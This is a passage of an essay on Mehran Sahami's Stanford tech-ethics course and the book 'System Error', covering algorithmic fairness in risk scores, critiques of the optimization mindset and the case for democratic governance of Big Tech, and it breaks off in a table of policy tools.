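# Mehran Sahami and "System Error": the critique of Big Tech and the case for democratic governance

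## Sahami's career, the Stanford ethics course and the book that grew out of it

Mehran Sahami is an Iranian-American computer scientist who teaches at Stanford University and chairs its computer science department. Sahami, the philosopher Rob Reich and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein wrote *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot* (2021), a critique of Big Tech companies such as Google, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Apple. The three argue that technologists have come to treat efficiency as good in itself, without asking whether their goals are worth pursuing. They also argue that when a technology creates a conflict between values, such as privacy and security, elected and accountable public institutions, rather than companies, should settle it. The book grew out of an undergraduate course that the three began teaching in 2019.

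Sahami finished his doctorate at Stanford in 1999. He worked on machine learning, in which a program works out rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. "A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail", a 1998 paper of his, was an early use of it that applied probability to separating spam from real mail. He spent a decade in industry, partly as a senior research scientist at Google, and then returned to Stanford. Stanford University's profile *Mehran Sahami* lists him as associate chair for education from 2007 to 2022 and as chair of the department from 2023, a post he still held in September 2026. His formal title there is Tencent Chair, after the Chinese internet company, a sign of how close the department is to the industry he criticizes. He also co-chaired the international task force that wrote the 2013 guidelines for computer science degrees.

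Sahami explains why he teaches ethics on a slide in Reich and Sahami's *CS 182*, the opening lecture of the winter 2026 course. In industry, he writes, he saw that many decisions with social consequences result from decisions made in code, such as how to rank search results, what to recommend in a social network and which objective function to use in a machine-learning algorithm. An objective function is the quantity that a program tries to maximize or minimize. An engineer who chooses "minutes spent on the site" as that quantity influences how millions of people spend their time, but may think of the choice as a technical detail. Sahami adds that the people writing the code often do not consider or even identify such consequences until a scandal forces them to. He cites Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data for political campaigns.

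Reich is a professor of political science who directed Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society when the course began. Weinstein worked on national security in the Obama administration. In the month the book came out, all three spoke to Phyllis Jordan, in *Charting an Ethical Course for Technology’s Future*, about what had brought them together. Sahami said that the number of computer science majors at Stanford had grown about fourfold in some fifteen years, and that he kept meeting students who wanted to found a company but couldn't name a problem it would solve. Reich wanted a cultural shift, on campus and then perhaps in Silicon Valley. Weinstein gave the book's central argument, which is that the design of a technology favours some values over others, that people disagree about values, and that a society therefore needs a way to reconcile those disagreements, which for him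 means democracy.

The book follows that order. It begins with how technologists think and the money behind them, then covers four areas of conflict (algorithmic decisions, privacy, automation and online speech), and ends with what democracies can do. The four areas were also the four units of the course when the book appeared.

### How the course works

Computer ethics at Stanford is much older than the techlash, the public turn against technology companies in the late 2010s. Lesiv (2018), in *CS + Ethics*, traced it to a discussion class that the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum started in the 1980s, when they were worried about military computing. The department later made ethics a requirement, and Eric Roberts, who had taken over the class, came to feel that many students thought it took time away from their start-ups. By spring 2018 the instructor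 was a master's student, and four weeks into the quarter nobody from the department had come to watch him teach. The previous term, another instructor, Keith Winstein, had asked 150 students how many of them expected to write software that would affect people's safety, and two raised their hands.

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein, with the research fellow Hilary Cohen, rebuilt this class. They first taught the new version in 2019 as CS 181, and Stanford renumbered it CS 182 the following winter. Students look at each topic as a technologist, as a philosopher and as a policymaker. The 2026 opening lecture sets out the plan as a grid:

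| Topic | Value at stake | Technical approach | Policy or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores for criminal defendants | Fairness | Ways of measuring and improving an algorithm's fairness | Due process and equal protection |
| Face recognition | Privacy | Differential privacy (adding random noise to statistics so that they give away little about any one person) | California Consumer Privacy Act |
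| Social media | Speech | Content moderation | Reform of the Communications Decency Act |
| Generative AI | Openness | Benchmarking | California's SB 1047, a bill on AI safety |

The winter 2026 syllabus, Reich and Sahami's *CS182* (2026), names the corresponding units Algorithmic Decision-Making; Data Collection, Privacy, and Civil Liberties; Power of Private Platforms; and Frontier AI. Of the five assignments, a technical exercise on algorithmic decisions counts for 14% of the grade and another on a social network for 6%. A philosophy paper, a group policy assignment and a final reflection count for 20% each, and participation makes up the rest. The programming therefore counts as much as the philosophy paper. For students who use the course to meet their writing requirement, the paper and its revision count for 30%.

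Much of this dates from 2019. That year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly*, students looked for bias in a decision-making algorithm, simulated political polarization on social media, weighed privacy against security and wrote a memo to the campus leadership on how to regulate driverless vehicles. The course still includes the bias exercise and the social network. A unit on frontier AI has replaced the one on autonomous systems, so the policy memo is now about generative AI. Reich and Sahami taught the 2026 course without Weinstein.

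*Teaching Computer Ethics: A Deeply Multidisciplinary Approach* (Reich, Sahami and colleagues, 2020) describes the course its four founders designed. It is a stand-alone course with instructors from computer science, philosophy and political science, and every student completes all the assignments, which include programming, a philosophy paper and a policy memo. Reich told Jordan that the computer science students, well over half the class by Sahami's estimate, were in general scared of the philosophy paper and the policy memo. On the evaluations they tended to call the programming very easy, while students from philosophy and political science found it very hard. Sahami added that a majority named the philosophy paper as the assignment they had learned most from. This is encouraging, but it reflects only what students thought while they were taking the course.

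*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), a study of teaching at Northeastern University, repeats a common view among specialists that a single ethics course, cut off from the rest of the curriculum, is unlikely to have lasting effects. The alternative is to put short ethics lessons inside ordinary programming courses. Reich described an effort to do this at Stanford as a complement to CS 182, intended to make the subject unavoidable. Goetze (2023) places ethics teaching on a scale from multidisciplinary through interdisciplinary to transdisciplinary. CS 182 seems to sit between the first two. Each professor lectures on his own subject, as the syllabus explains, and the subjects are combined mostly in the assignments and weekly discussion sections.

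The harshest criticism comes from a student who took the 2019 class and wrote about it in the Stanford Review, a conservative campus paper. The article, *CS182*, calls the philosophy shallow (a five-minute primer on John Rawls, a few pages on the Panopticon), the politics progressive and the technical work sloppy. The writer reports that in the exercise on criminal risk, one student met the "fairness" requirement by hiding defendants' previous offences from the program, though these were perhaps the most useful information it had. The trick illustrates the problem the exercise posed, because it improved one measure by making another worse. The complaint about rigour has some merit, but it is one person's account of the first run, and the 2026 reading list for the same unit includes long extracts on Rawls and the main technical papers on fairness.

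### A worked example: when two kinds of fairness conflict

Reich and Sahami open this unit with a lecture, *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, that uses grading as an example. They list possible ways to grade the class: on a curve, against a fixed standard, by improvement, by hours worked, or even at random. Each is an algorithm, and several are fair in some reasonable sense. Reich and Sahami distinguish fair outcomes from fair procedures, and add that deciding which similarities between people are relevant, which matters in criminal justice, is not a mathematical question.

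A hypothetical court uses a risk score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In one group of 100 defendants, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. The score works equally well in both groups by two sensible tests, because in each it flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Future reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
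| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Someone in the first group who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to get the label as a similar person in the second. Nobody put this into the score. It follows from the numbers, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula:

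false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × share of reoffenders caught

Here p is the base rate, the proportion of the group who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the proportion of flagged people who reoffend. For both groups, a PPV of 0.8 makes the middle term 0.25, and multiplying that by the share of reoffenders caught, 0.8, gives 0.2. The first term is 1 in the first group (50 reoffenders to 50 others) and 0.25 in the second (20 to 80), so the false positive rates are 20% and 5%. A group with more reoffenders has more correct flags and proportionally more false ones, and those false flags fall on a smaller number of people who would not have reoffended.

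A court could equalize the false positive rates, but doing so would create other problems. It could flag 12 more harmless people in the second group, raising the rate there to 20%. Then only half of the people labeled in that group would reoffend, and a judge would have to read the same label differently depending on the group. Or the court could cut the first group's rate to 5% while ensuring that 80% of the people labeled there would still reoffend, but it would then catch only about 10 of that group's 50 future reoffenders. The conflict would disappear if prediction were perfect, because there would be no false flags, or if the base rates were equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a closely related result for scores that give probabilities. They set three conditions: a score means the same thing in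 each group, people who reoffend get the same average score in each group, and so do people who do not reoffend. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, no method can meet all three, whether a machine or a human does the scoring.

This is the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Students studied it in 2019 through the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose prison sentence depended partly on its proprietary code. In 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Of the people rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years. But among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high rating meant much the same for both races. ProPublica replied that this was the view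 of the judges who used the score, and that a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal would see it very differently.

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their figures right. Chouldechova reanalyzed the data on 6,150 defendants and found that the score satisfied Northpointe's test at cutoffs of 4 or above on its ten-point scale, but failed ProPublica's at every cutoff. With recorded reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, some imbalance was unavoidable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how the journalists had built the dataset. The mistake had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. The 51% and 39% are therefore probably too high as well, though the argument holds as long as the two rates differ.

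A deeper problem is that "reoffending" in these data means a new arrest, which is a proxy for new crimes because those are hard to measure directly. The Stanford students learned from earlier research that police stop and arrest some groups more than others, so part of the gap in base rates may reflect policing and not crime. The mathematics is the same either way, because it starts from the recorded rates, and it can't be used to judge whether those rates are just.

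Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a fairness measure, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Requiring equal false positive rates gives priority to defendants who would not reoffend, while requiring that a label mean the same for everyone gives priority to the reliability of the information the judge sees. It also matters whether the court uses a high score to impose a longer sentence or to offer a place in a support programme. In the terms of the syllabus, a utilitarian might accept the tool because it makes the community safer, while someone who starts from duties and rights might object to how it treats the individual. An engineer who picks a fairness measure takes a side in that argument, knowingly or not, which is a clear example of what Sahami says he saw in industry.

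### Can a course compete with a salary?

Reich and Sahami raise the obvious objection that none of this will matter once a recruiter contacts a student. A slide in the opening lecture quotes Ms. Brown, a student quoted in The New York Times who had watched classmates criticize Facebook and then join it: "Everyone cares about ethics in tech before they get a contract."

There is little evidence on what ethics courses change, and most of it concerns attitudes. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), on Harvard's programme of ethics lessons inside technical courses, reports that over 80% of students in every course found the sessions interesting. The Northeastern study describes itself as an early step. The most useful review, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), notes that only a few studies have observed students applying what they learned in real situations. In one line of work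 it summarizes, a single ethics lesson raised first-year students' interest and confidence in handling ethical issues. More lessons in the same term did not raise that confidence further, and the scores fell between terms until a new lesson restored them.

Abdalla and colleagues then surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their actual job searches. All came from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. On a scale from 1 (most important) to 7, they put pay first among the six listed factors, at 2.31 on average, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Respondents who had applied to a company whose record conflicted with a concern they had voiced were told of the conflict, and 55% of them said they were now less likely to apply. Some of the rest cited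 prestige or salary, and several people, especially in Canada, wrote that they were desperate for any job.

This suggests that a course is not enough, but it does not show that such courses do nothing. The sample is small and self-selected, and there is no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, who might have ranked ethics lower still. Survey volunteers also tend to be more socially engaged than average, so students in general probably rank ethics a little lower than this sample did. Still, the 55% figure shows that information did change at least what people said they would do.

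Reports from campuses are no more decisive. In January 2020, The New York Times' *‘Techlash’ Hits College Campuses* described students who felt they had to justify a job at Facebook, and engineers who turned recruiters away. Former recruiters had told CNBC that acceptances of Facebook's engineering offers had fallen by as much as 40%, a figure Facebook disputed. The sociologist Amy Binder, who studies how elite universities steer graduates into prestigious careers, expected students to grow more hesitant but still take the jobs. Times Higher Education's *Stanford students sour on big-tech careers amid ethics concerns* described a doctoral student who helped teach a 250-student course on technology ethics and had declined an interview at Google. Her reason, though, was Google's dismissal of a researcher who had criticized bias in algorithms, so it is hard to credit the course with her decision.

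Incentives still influence people after they sign the contract. The three professors also ran a version of the course with the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta for people already in the industry. Weinstein told Jordan that the demand had overwhelmed them. Participants wanted somewhere to question their own companies' choices without fear for their promotion. They had already noticed the ethical problem but could not safely raise it at work, and more ethics teaching would not have changed that.

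So the objection holds against ethics teaching as the only remedy, but it is much weaker against Sahami and his co-authors, who never proposed to leave the matter to engineers' consciences. If well-taught people still choose the money, that is a reason to change the rules under which it is made. A few students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey had reached this conclusion on their own. They thought the responsibility lay with managers or lawmakers, and one hoped for legislation.

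## The argument against treating everything as an optimization problem

To optimize is to find the choice that makes a quantity as large or as small as possible. An optimization problem consists of the variables one can change, an objective function that defines the quantity, and any constraints on the choice. Wu (2019), in *Optimize What?*, gives the example of a farmer deciding how much corn and wheat to grow. The variables are the amounts of each crop, the objective may be profit, and the constraints are the limited land and seed.

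Sahami and his co-authors accept this technique. Weinstein co-wrote a 2018 paper in *Science* on assigning refugees by algorithm to improve their integration, and Reich and Sahami list it among the optional readings for their course. All three object to the optimization mindset, the habit of treating every problem as one of optimization and efficiency as good in itself. An economist might do the first without the second, modeling every decision as an optimization problem but seeing efficiency only as a tool.

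System Error traces the habit to how computer scientists are trained. An excerpt from its first chapter, published in Time, says that courses often define an algorithm's goal as an optimal solution to a problem already stated in computational terms. It also says that a Stanford colleague of Sahami and his co-authors tells students that everything in life is an optimization problem. The excerpt doesn't name the colleague, but Wu, who studied at Stanford, attributes almost the same sentence to Stephen Boyd, who teaches a popular graduate course on optimization there. The sentence is true in a trivial sense, because for any choice, someone can write a formula that gives it the highest score. For the same reason, it offers no guidance until people know what is worth maximizing.

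### Efficiency, proxies and conflicting goals

In their lecture on the optimization mindset, Reich and Sahami describe what they call the engineer's error. It starts with the idea that doing something efficiently is better than doing it inefficiently, and that optimizing is better still. Combined with the belief that everything is an optimization problem, this makes efficiency look intrinsically good. The first step is mistaken because efficiency is better only when the thing is worth doing. A campaign that spreads false medical advice does less harm if it wastes half its budget. Efficiency is good only as a means, so people have to judge the end separately.

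Their examples of useful inefficiency are speed bumps near schools, judges who encourage juries to take their time, and news organizations that wait for the polls to close before calling an election. A defender of optimization could reply that these are efficient ways of pursuing other goals, such as protecting children. This is fair, and the authors half concede it when they write that everything depends on the goal. Nabiha Syed, then president of the news site The Markup, told a story that illustrates this in Unfinished's *The internet needs new systems that aren’t only centered around efficiency*, a conversation with Reich. After jury duty, her father, an engineer, asked the judge why the trial had taken five days when one would have done. The judge asked whether, with his own freedom at stake, he would want to optimize for efficiency or for getting it right. The judge was still talking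 about optimizing, but for a different goal. Still, a defendant may be owed a careful hearing even when a hasty one would reach the same verdict, and a formula that scores only verdicts would leave that out.

The argument then adds three premises. The first is that the goal being optimized may be bad, or at least not worth much. *System Error* questions whether people ultimately care about more screen time, more clicks on advertisements or more purchases of recommended items, yet engineers at Big Tech companies often pursue such goals without examining them.

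The second is that worthy ends are often hard to measure. Engineers need a number, so they replace a goal like "connecting people" or "happiness" with a proxy. Facebook's mission was to give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together. In a 2016 internal memo, which the Time excerpt quotes, its vice president Andrew Bosworth called whatever helped the company connect more people more often "*de facto* good". *System Error* takes the memo as evidence that the company had reduced its mission to growth in the number of users. That number counts a new member who finds a mob to join as just as much of a success as one who finds old friends. It also leaves out privacy, hate speech and political polarization. In the Unfinished conversation, Reich names a different measure, engagement on the platform, which has the same problem because people can spend hours on a site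 without feeling any closer to each other.

The third is that worthy goals conflict, so maximizing one can damage the others. The lecture's main example is Soylent, a meal replacement powder that the software engineer Rob Rhinehart conceived in 2013 because he found buying food, cooking and cleaning up inefficient. Soylent may supply the day's nutrients with little time and money, but food is also a source of pleasure, a reason to eat with others and a way of passing on a culture. *System Error* calls the larger version of this problem a "success disaster", in which technologists achieve their aim but harm other things in the process. Farmers once needed 55 days to raise a chicken for slaughter and now need 35, but the change has also increased greenhouse gas emissions and the risk that viruses will pass from animals to people.

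Soylent is weak evidence of harm, because nobody has to buy it and someone who drinks it at lunch can still have dinner with friends. *System Error* acknowledges this and argues that the trouble starts when a technology becomes so widespread that people can't avoid it. Facebook's moderation rules governed what more than three billion people could post, and a user who disliked them could not simply switch to something else. The book also describes hypothetical cars that issue a ticket whenever the driver speeds and, after enough tickets, a warrant for the driver's arrest. Such cars would enforce the speed limit almost perfectly, but they would reduce drivers' privacy and their freedom to judge when a trip is urgent.

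### Could a better formula solve the problem?

An engineer has a ready answer to all this, which is to put the missing goals into the formula. Suppose that a company is choosing between three versions of a news feed. It knows how many minutes a day people spend on each, and it asks them to rate the worth of that time out of 10. If it maximizes minutes alone, it picks the first feed, which users rate lowest. It could instead maximize

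minutes + w × worth,

where the weight w is the number of minutes the company would give up for one more point of worth.

| Feed | Minutes a day | Worth | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 5 | Total if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 2 | 62 | 70 | 100 |
| Second | 45 | 7 | 52 | 80 | 185 |
| Third | 30 | 8 | 38 | 70 | 190 |

The first feed wins if w is below 3, the second if w is between 3 and 15, and the third if w is above 15. Each switching point is the number of minutes lost per point of worth gained. Moving from the first feed to the second loses 15 minutes and gains 5 points, or 3 minutes a point. Moving from the second to the third loses another 15 minutes and gains a single point.

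So optimization can handle more than one goal, and it is useful here. It would reject a feed with 40 minutes of use and a rating of 6, because the second feed is better on both measures. It also shows how many minutes of use must be given up for each extra point of rating, which a promise to "balance" engagement and well-being would not. This is consistent with *System Error*, which itself argues that technology requires people to be explicit about their values and how they trade them off. But the table contains no reason to prefer a weight of 1 to a weight of 20. An advertising executive and a worried parent could choose different weights and both do the sums correctly. The mathematics finds the best feed for a given w, but it doesn't determine what w should be or who should set it. *System Error* argues that democratic institutions should decide who sets it.

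The company might try to avoid the choice by asking users how many minutes they would trade for a better feed. But it would still be deciding that users' preferences should count, that it may average them, and that it can ignore the harm a rumour on the feed might do to people outside the platform. The rating is also only a proxy for worth, and people may rate a feed highly even if it misinforms them. Adding terms to a formula helps only with goals that someone has already found a way to measure.

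The company could instead replace the weight with a constraint and maximize minutes only among feeds rated at least 5. It would then choose the second feed. If the engineers later build a feed with 55 minutes of use and a rating of exactly 5, the company will switch to it, because the rule gives no credit for ratings above the minimum. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes this as a general tendency: solutions "bump up against" their constraints. A developer who must include some rent-stabilized flats in a profitable tower will tend to include the fewest the rule allows. The paper compares two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximize profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximize access within a budget. Both plans account for access and money, but they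 can lead to very different bus services.

The outcome can even depend on whether the rule uses a weight or a minimum rating. If users had rated the second feed 4 instead of 7, it would lose at every value of w, to the first feed at low weights and to the third at high ones. A rule that required a rating of at least 4 and then maximized minutes would choose the second feed. Laufer and his co-authors regard optimization as a powerful tool, but they object to people treating its results as neutral when such choices have shaped them. An engineer who states those choices openly and lets others dispute them is still optimizing, but does not have the mindset that Sahami and his co-authors criticize.

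### Evidence from algorithms that predict people's futures

Facebook and Soylent are only examples, and a critic could find others with better outcomes. The course also assigns a more systematic work, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits anyone above a certain test score or trains a program to imitate its admissions officers.

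Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences to study closely. Besides COMPAS, the eight include a county's tool for deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment, software for screening job applicants, and Facebook's system for predicting suicide risk. They checked each case for seven flaws and reported concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every case.

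Several of the flaws are versions of the proxy problem. ImpactPro, a program from the health company Optum, used patients' costs to stand in for medical need. Costs are a poor guide to need when some people have less access to care, because a sick person who can't see a doctor costs little. People may also change their behavior in response to a proxy. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Wang and colleagues point out that this would have given people with kidney trouble a reason to neglect their kidneys, since failure at a younger age would have improved their chances of a transplant.

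Even if the measure were perfect, people would still have to work out how to respond to an accurate prediction. A program may correctly flag a student as likely to drop out, but tutoring would not help if the student is leaving because of a move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite research in which setting higher bail for defendants who looked likely to reoffend made them more likely to do so.

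The predictions are often not very accurate either. Researchers found that COMPAS did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. The software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the tool by the time a 2021 study measured its score at 0.63.

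Not everyone accepts that the approach is so broadly flawed. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, whose work on fairness the course also uses, and other researchers have argued that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Their example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which depends only on the forecast because umbrellas don't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across any social problem like this, because choosing the best intervention always required knowing its effects.

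Wang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before using them. The abstract of the 2024 version instead says that serious concerns cause this kind of system to "fail on its own terms". This claim is easier to test. A vendor who promises accuracy, fairness and savings can be judged by those promises, and the evidence suggests that vendors often fail to keep them. It is harder to show that the systems are illegitimate by default. The eight cases are consequential and well documented but not a random sample, and some of the evidence is circumstantial because companies disclose so little. Whether a flawed algorithm should be dropped also depends on what would replace it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. They suggest that simple formulas people can work out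 by hand may do about as well as machine learning in many tasks. Such formulas are still a form of automation, but they are easier to inspect and challenge.

### Is profit the real cause?

None of this shows that an engineer's habit of mind caused the harm. If the company with three news feeds earns its money from advertising, it may choose the first feed even though it knows that users think little of it. In that case, its engineers maximized what their employer wanted without confusing minutes with human connection, and a course on the difference between means and ends would not change how the company earns its money.

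Sridhar Ramaswamy, who ran Google's advertising business, described something like this in the conversation with Reich. Google's early staff were rather embarrassed by advertising and preferred to talk about search and e-mail. But the company wanted to keep growing, and advertisements took up more and more space. Ramaswamy said no single decision was wrong, but ten years of such decisions left advertising dominant. The teams optimized for attention "because attention equals money".

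Wu makes the argument from the left. He writes that optimization was mainly a planning tool for its first half-century. Soviet economists used it for central planning, Western companies used it to lay out factories, and the US Air Force used it to plan the bombing of Soviet railways. Under capitalism, he argues, the overriding objective is profit, which is at best a distant proxy for human welfare, and computer science courses teach students to pursue objectives without asking political questions about them. Wu accepts that the optimization mindset exists, but he thinks it serves an economic system, and he sees ethics teaching that doesn't question that system as part of the problem.

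Sahami and his co-authors have described the cause in different ways. In the book's publicity, reproduced by Stanford CCSRE, the university's centre for the study of race and ethnicity, "the root of our current predicament" is Big Tech's focus on optimization. At a book talk reported in The Stanford Daily's *‘System Error, Live!’* (2021), Reich said the problem was "the mindset of the entire ecosystem" rather than Facebook or its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Sahami gave more weight to money. He said the industry's ties to venture capital create incentives that push people towards profit, and that a "relentless push for profits" can displace worthier goals and narrow how people make decisions. A passage from the book quoted on Goodreads' *System Error* page combines the two explanations, tracing technologists' values to "the marriage of the optimization mindset and the profit motive".

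That combined version is the most defensible, because either cause can do damage alone. In 2013 the Dutch government began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, though no shareholder stood to gain. Some of the parents ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Reboot Required*, a conservative reviewer of the book similarly argues that "mindless optimization" can afflict regulators too, though his example, a California legislator's campaign to reclassify gig drivers, looks more like single-mindedness than the pursuit of a number. Conversely, companies were squeezing workers and suppliers for profit long before anyone taught optimization to programmers.

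It may be impossible to tell from the software alone whether the optimization mindset or the pursuit of profit caused a particular harm. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company whose program picks the cheapest textile factory, where conditions turn out to be dangerous. The formula would be identical whether the designer never thought about working conditions or left them out on purpose, so investigators would need memos and testimony to tell which it was. Calling the mindset the "root" of the problem at Big Tech overstates its role, because accounts like Ramaswamy's suggest that profit explains most of the choice of goals, while the mindset helps explain why so few people inside the companies objected.

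The British writer Phil Tinline takes up the connection with economics in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*. He starts with the mathematician George Dantzig, who in 1947, while working at the Pentagon, devised a method for finding the best of an astronomical number of possible plans, provided that someone had stated a precise goal. Tinline reads *System Error* as a warning that engineers have carried this way of thinking beyond the areas where it works. He adds that engineers' optimization merged with free-market economics in the 1990s, a history he thinks earlier critics missed. In his account, the merger produced "social optimization", the belief that measuring and maximizing can transform society as a whole. He argues that this belief favours whatever people can count and makes improvement the job of the individual with a fitness tracker, while leaving aside who holds power.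 Tinline doesn't want to abandon the technique, however. He notes that Dantzig was a planner for the state, and that governments could use optimization to reduce waste, or set strict limits on inequality and accept some loss of efficiency.

Tinline also contrasts the book with Dan Wang's *Breakneck* (2025), which describes nearly the opposite problem. Wang, a technology analyst, sees an American elite "made up mostly of lawyers, excelling at obstruction", and thinks it has much to learn from the engineers who govern China and are good at building things. But he also warns that China's leaders sometimes treat society as a system of liquid flows to be directed with valves, and the one-child and zero-Covid policies show how brutal the pursuit of a numerical target can be.

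The two pictures are compatible, because lawyers can slow down a country's construction projects while engineers tune its news feeds. Dan Wang's complaint is still a useful check on the argument from speed bumps and juries, because delay has drawbacks too and some slow procedures protect nobody. To tell a jury's deliberation from obstruction, one has to ask what the delay is for and whether that purpose is worth the wait, just as Reich and Sahami ask of efficiency.

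## The case for settling value conflicts through democratic institutions

When values conflict, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Sahami, Reich and Weinstein object that Big Tech companies now make many of these decisions in private, through the way they design their products.

In Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), Reich uses end-to-end encryption as an example of a value conflict. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which keeps out both the company and the police. This protects everyone's privacy, including that of people planning an attack. Apple gave more weight to safety in 2021, when it said it would scan photos uploaded to iCloud for images of child abuse. It dropped the plan the next year after privacy advocates objected, and it made both decisions itself. Social media companies face a similar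 choice, because stricter moderation limits hate speech and misinformation but also restricts free expression.

Such choices matter more as a product spreads. Sahami points out in Stanford News' *We all have the power to shape the future of technology* that someone may be happy to share personal details with friends, but that much of the planet has lost its privacy when that many people can see everyone's details. Misinformation that people read on a social network also affects those who never joined it.

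*System Error* applies the point to DoNotPay, a chatbot that the Stanford student Joshua Browder built to help people contest parking tickets. A profile cited in the book credits the app with defeating more than 160,000 tickets and keeping $4 million from city budgets. The book warns that one founder's dislike of tickets can undermine a rule that serves a public purpose. The Washington Free Beacon's reviewer replies that the app helps citizens, not a large corporation, through an opaque and infuriating process. The reviewer is more convincing here, since a driver wins only if the city's own appeals process cancels the ticket. Facebook's moderation is a stronger example because the company makes the final decision.

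Reich calls Mark Zuckerberg "the unelected governor — dictator, even" of the speech environment for more than three billion people. The strength of this criticism depends largely on whether users can leave. Newspaper editors are also unelected, but a reader who dislikes one paper can buy another.

Sahami argues that leaving a platform doesn't solve the problem. In an interview with Nonprofit Quarterly, he noted that about a million people a year die on the world's roads, and that nobody would accept "don't drive" as the answer. Societies have traffic lights, speed bumps and rules, and they still expect individuals to drive carefully. At a public event reported in the Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021), someone objected that the public had already decided collectively by freely adopting these products. Reich answered that at Facebook's size, private governance needs scrutiny,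 and that consumers can't fix such large problems individually. He could have added that joining Facebook because one's friends are there is weak evidence of which moderation rules one wants.

The road comparison is good on this point but makes regulation look easier than it is. Nearly everyone wants to avoid collisions, while people agree far less about which posts are harmful.

### Democracy as a referee

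Reich defends democracy as a way of "fairly refereeing" disagreements among citizens with different values, not as a system designed to produce the best outcome. He considers contempt for democracy the biggest danger of the optimization mindset, because institutions built to handle disagreement look broken to anyone who expects them to maximize something. *System Error* describes a dinner at which technology leaders discussed founding a new society devoted to scientific progress. When Reich asked whether it would be a democracy, one of them said no, because democracy "is too slow, and it holds science back." One dinner is weak evidence about an industry, but the remark shows how someone whose only goal is scientific progress would see other people's objections as mere delays.

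A small example supports Reich's view that the public's wishes are not a quantity to maximize. Suppose that three equally large groups of voters rank three policies on encrypted messages:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy advocates | Full encryption | Scanning for known abuse images | Police access with a warrant |
| Child-safety campaigners | Scanning for known abuse images | Police access with a warrant | Full encryption |
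| Opponents of mass surveillance | Police access with a warrant | Full encryption | Scanning for known abuse images |

Two groups out of three prefer full encryption to scanning, two prefer scanning to police access, and two prefer police access to full encryption. These majority preferences form a cycle, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If a legislature votes on two of the policies and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins. No policy here is "what the public wants", so people need a procedure they can accept even when they lose. But whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result, so a democratic procedure is not automatically fair.

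Democracy offers more than impartiality, which a coin toss would also provide. In College Board's *Patching the Technology of Democracy*, Weinstein says it also has equal participation, ways of combining people's preferences, and leaders who must answer to citizens. *System Error* adds that democracies can revise past decisions. When the interviewer asked whether democracy was obsolete, Weinstein replied that this depends on the alternative, which at present is to leave the decisions to companies and their investors.

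He also argues from results. When a factory pollutes a river, it harms people who never bought its products, so governments step in, and he thinks Big Tech has reached the point where they should do the same. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a referee. If regulation made things worse, that would count against the pollution argument, but under the argument from fairness the public would still have had a right to make the mistake. *System Error* needs both arguments, since few people would support a fair procedure that reliably made their lives worse.

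### From a free market to a ban

Reich and Sahami teach their students a range of policy tools that runs from leaving a technology alone to prohibiting it. Applied to software that screens job applicants, the tools could work like this:

| Tool | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Free market | Employers use whatever software they like |
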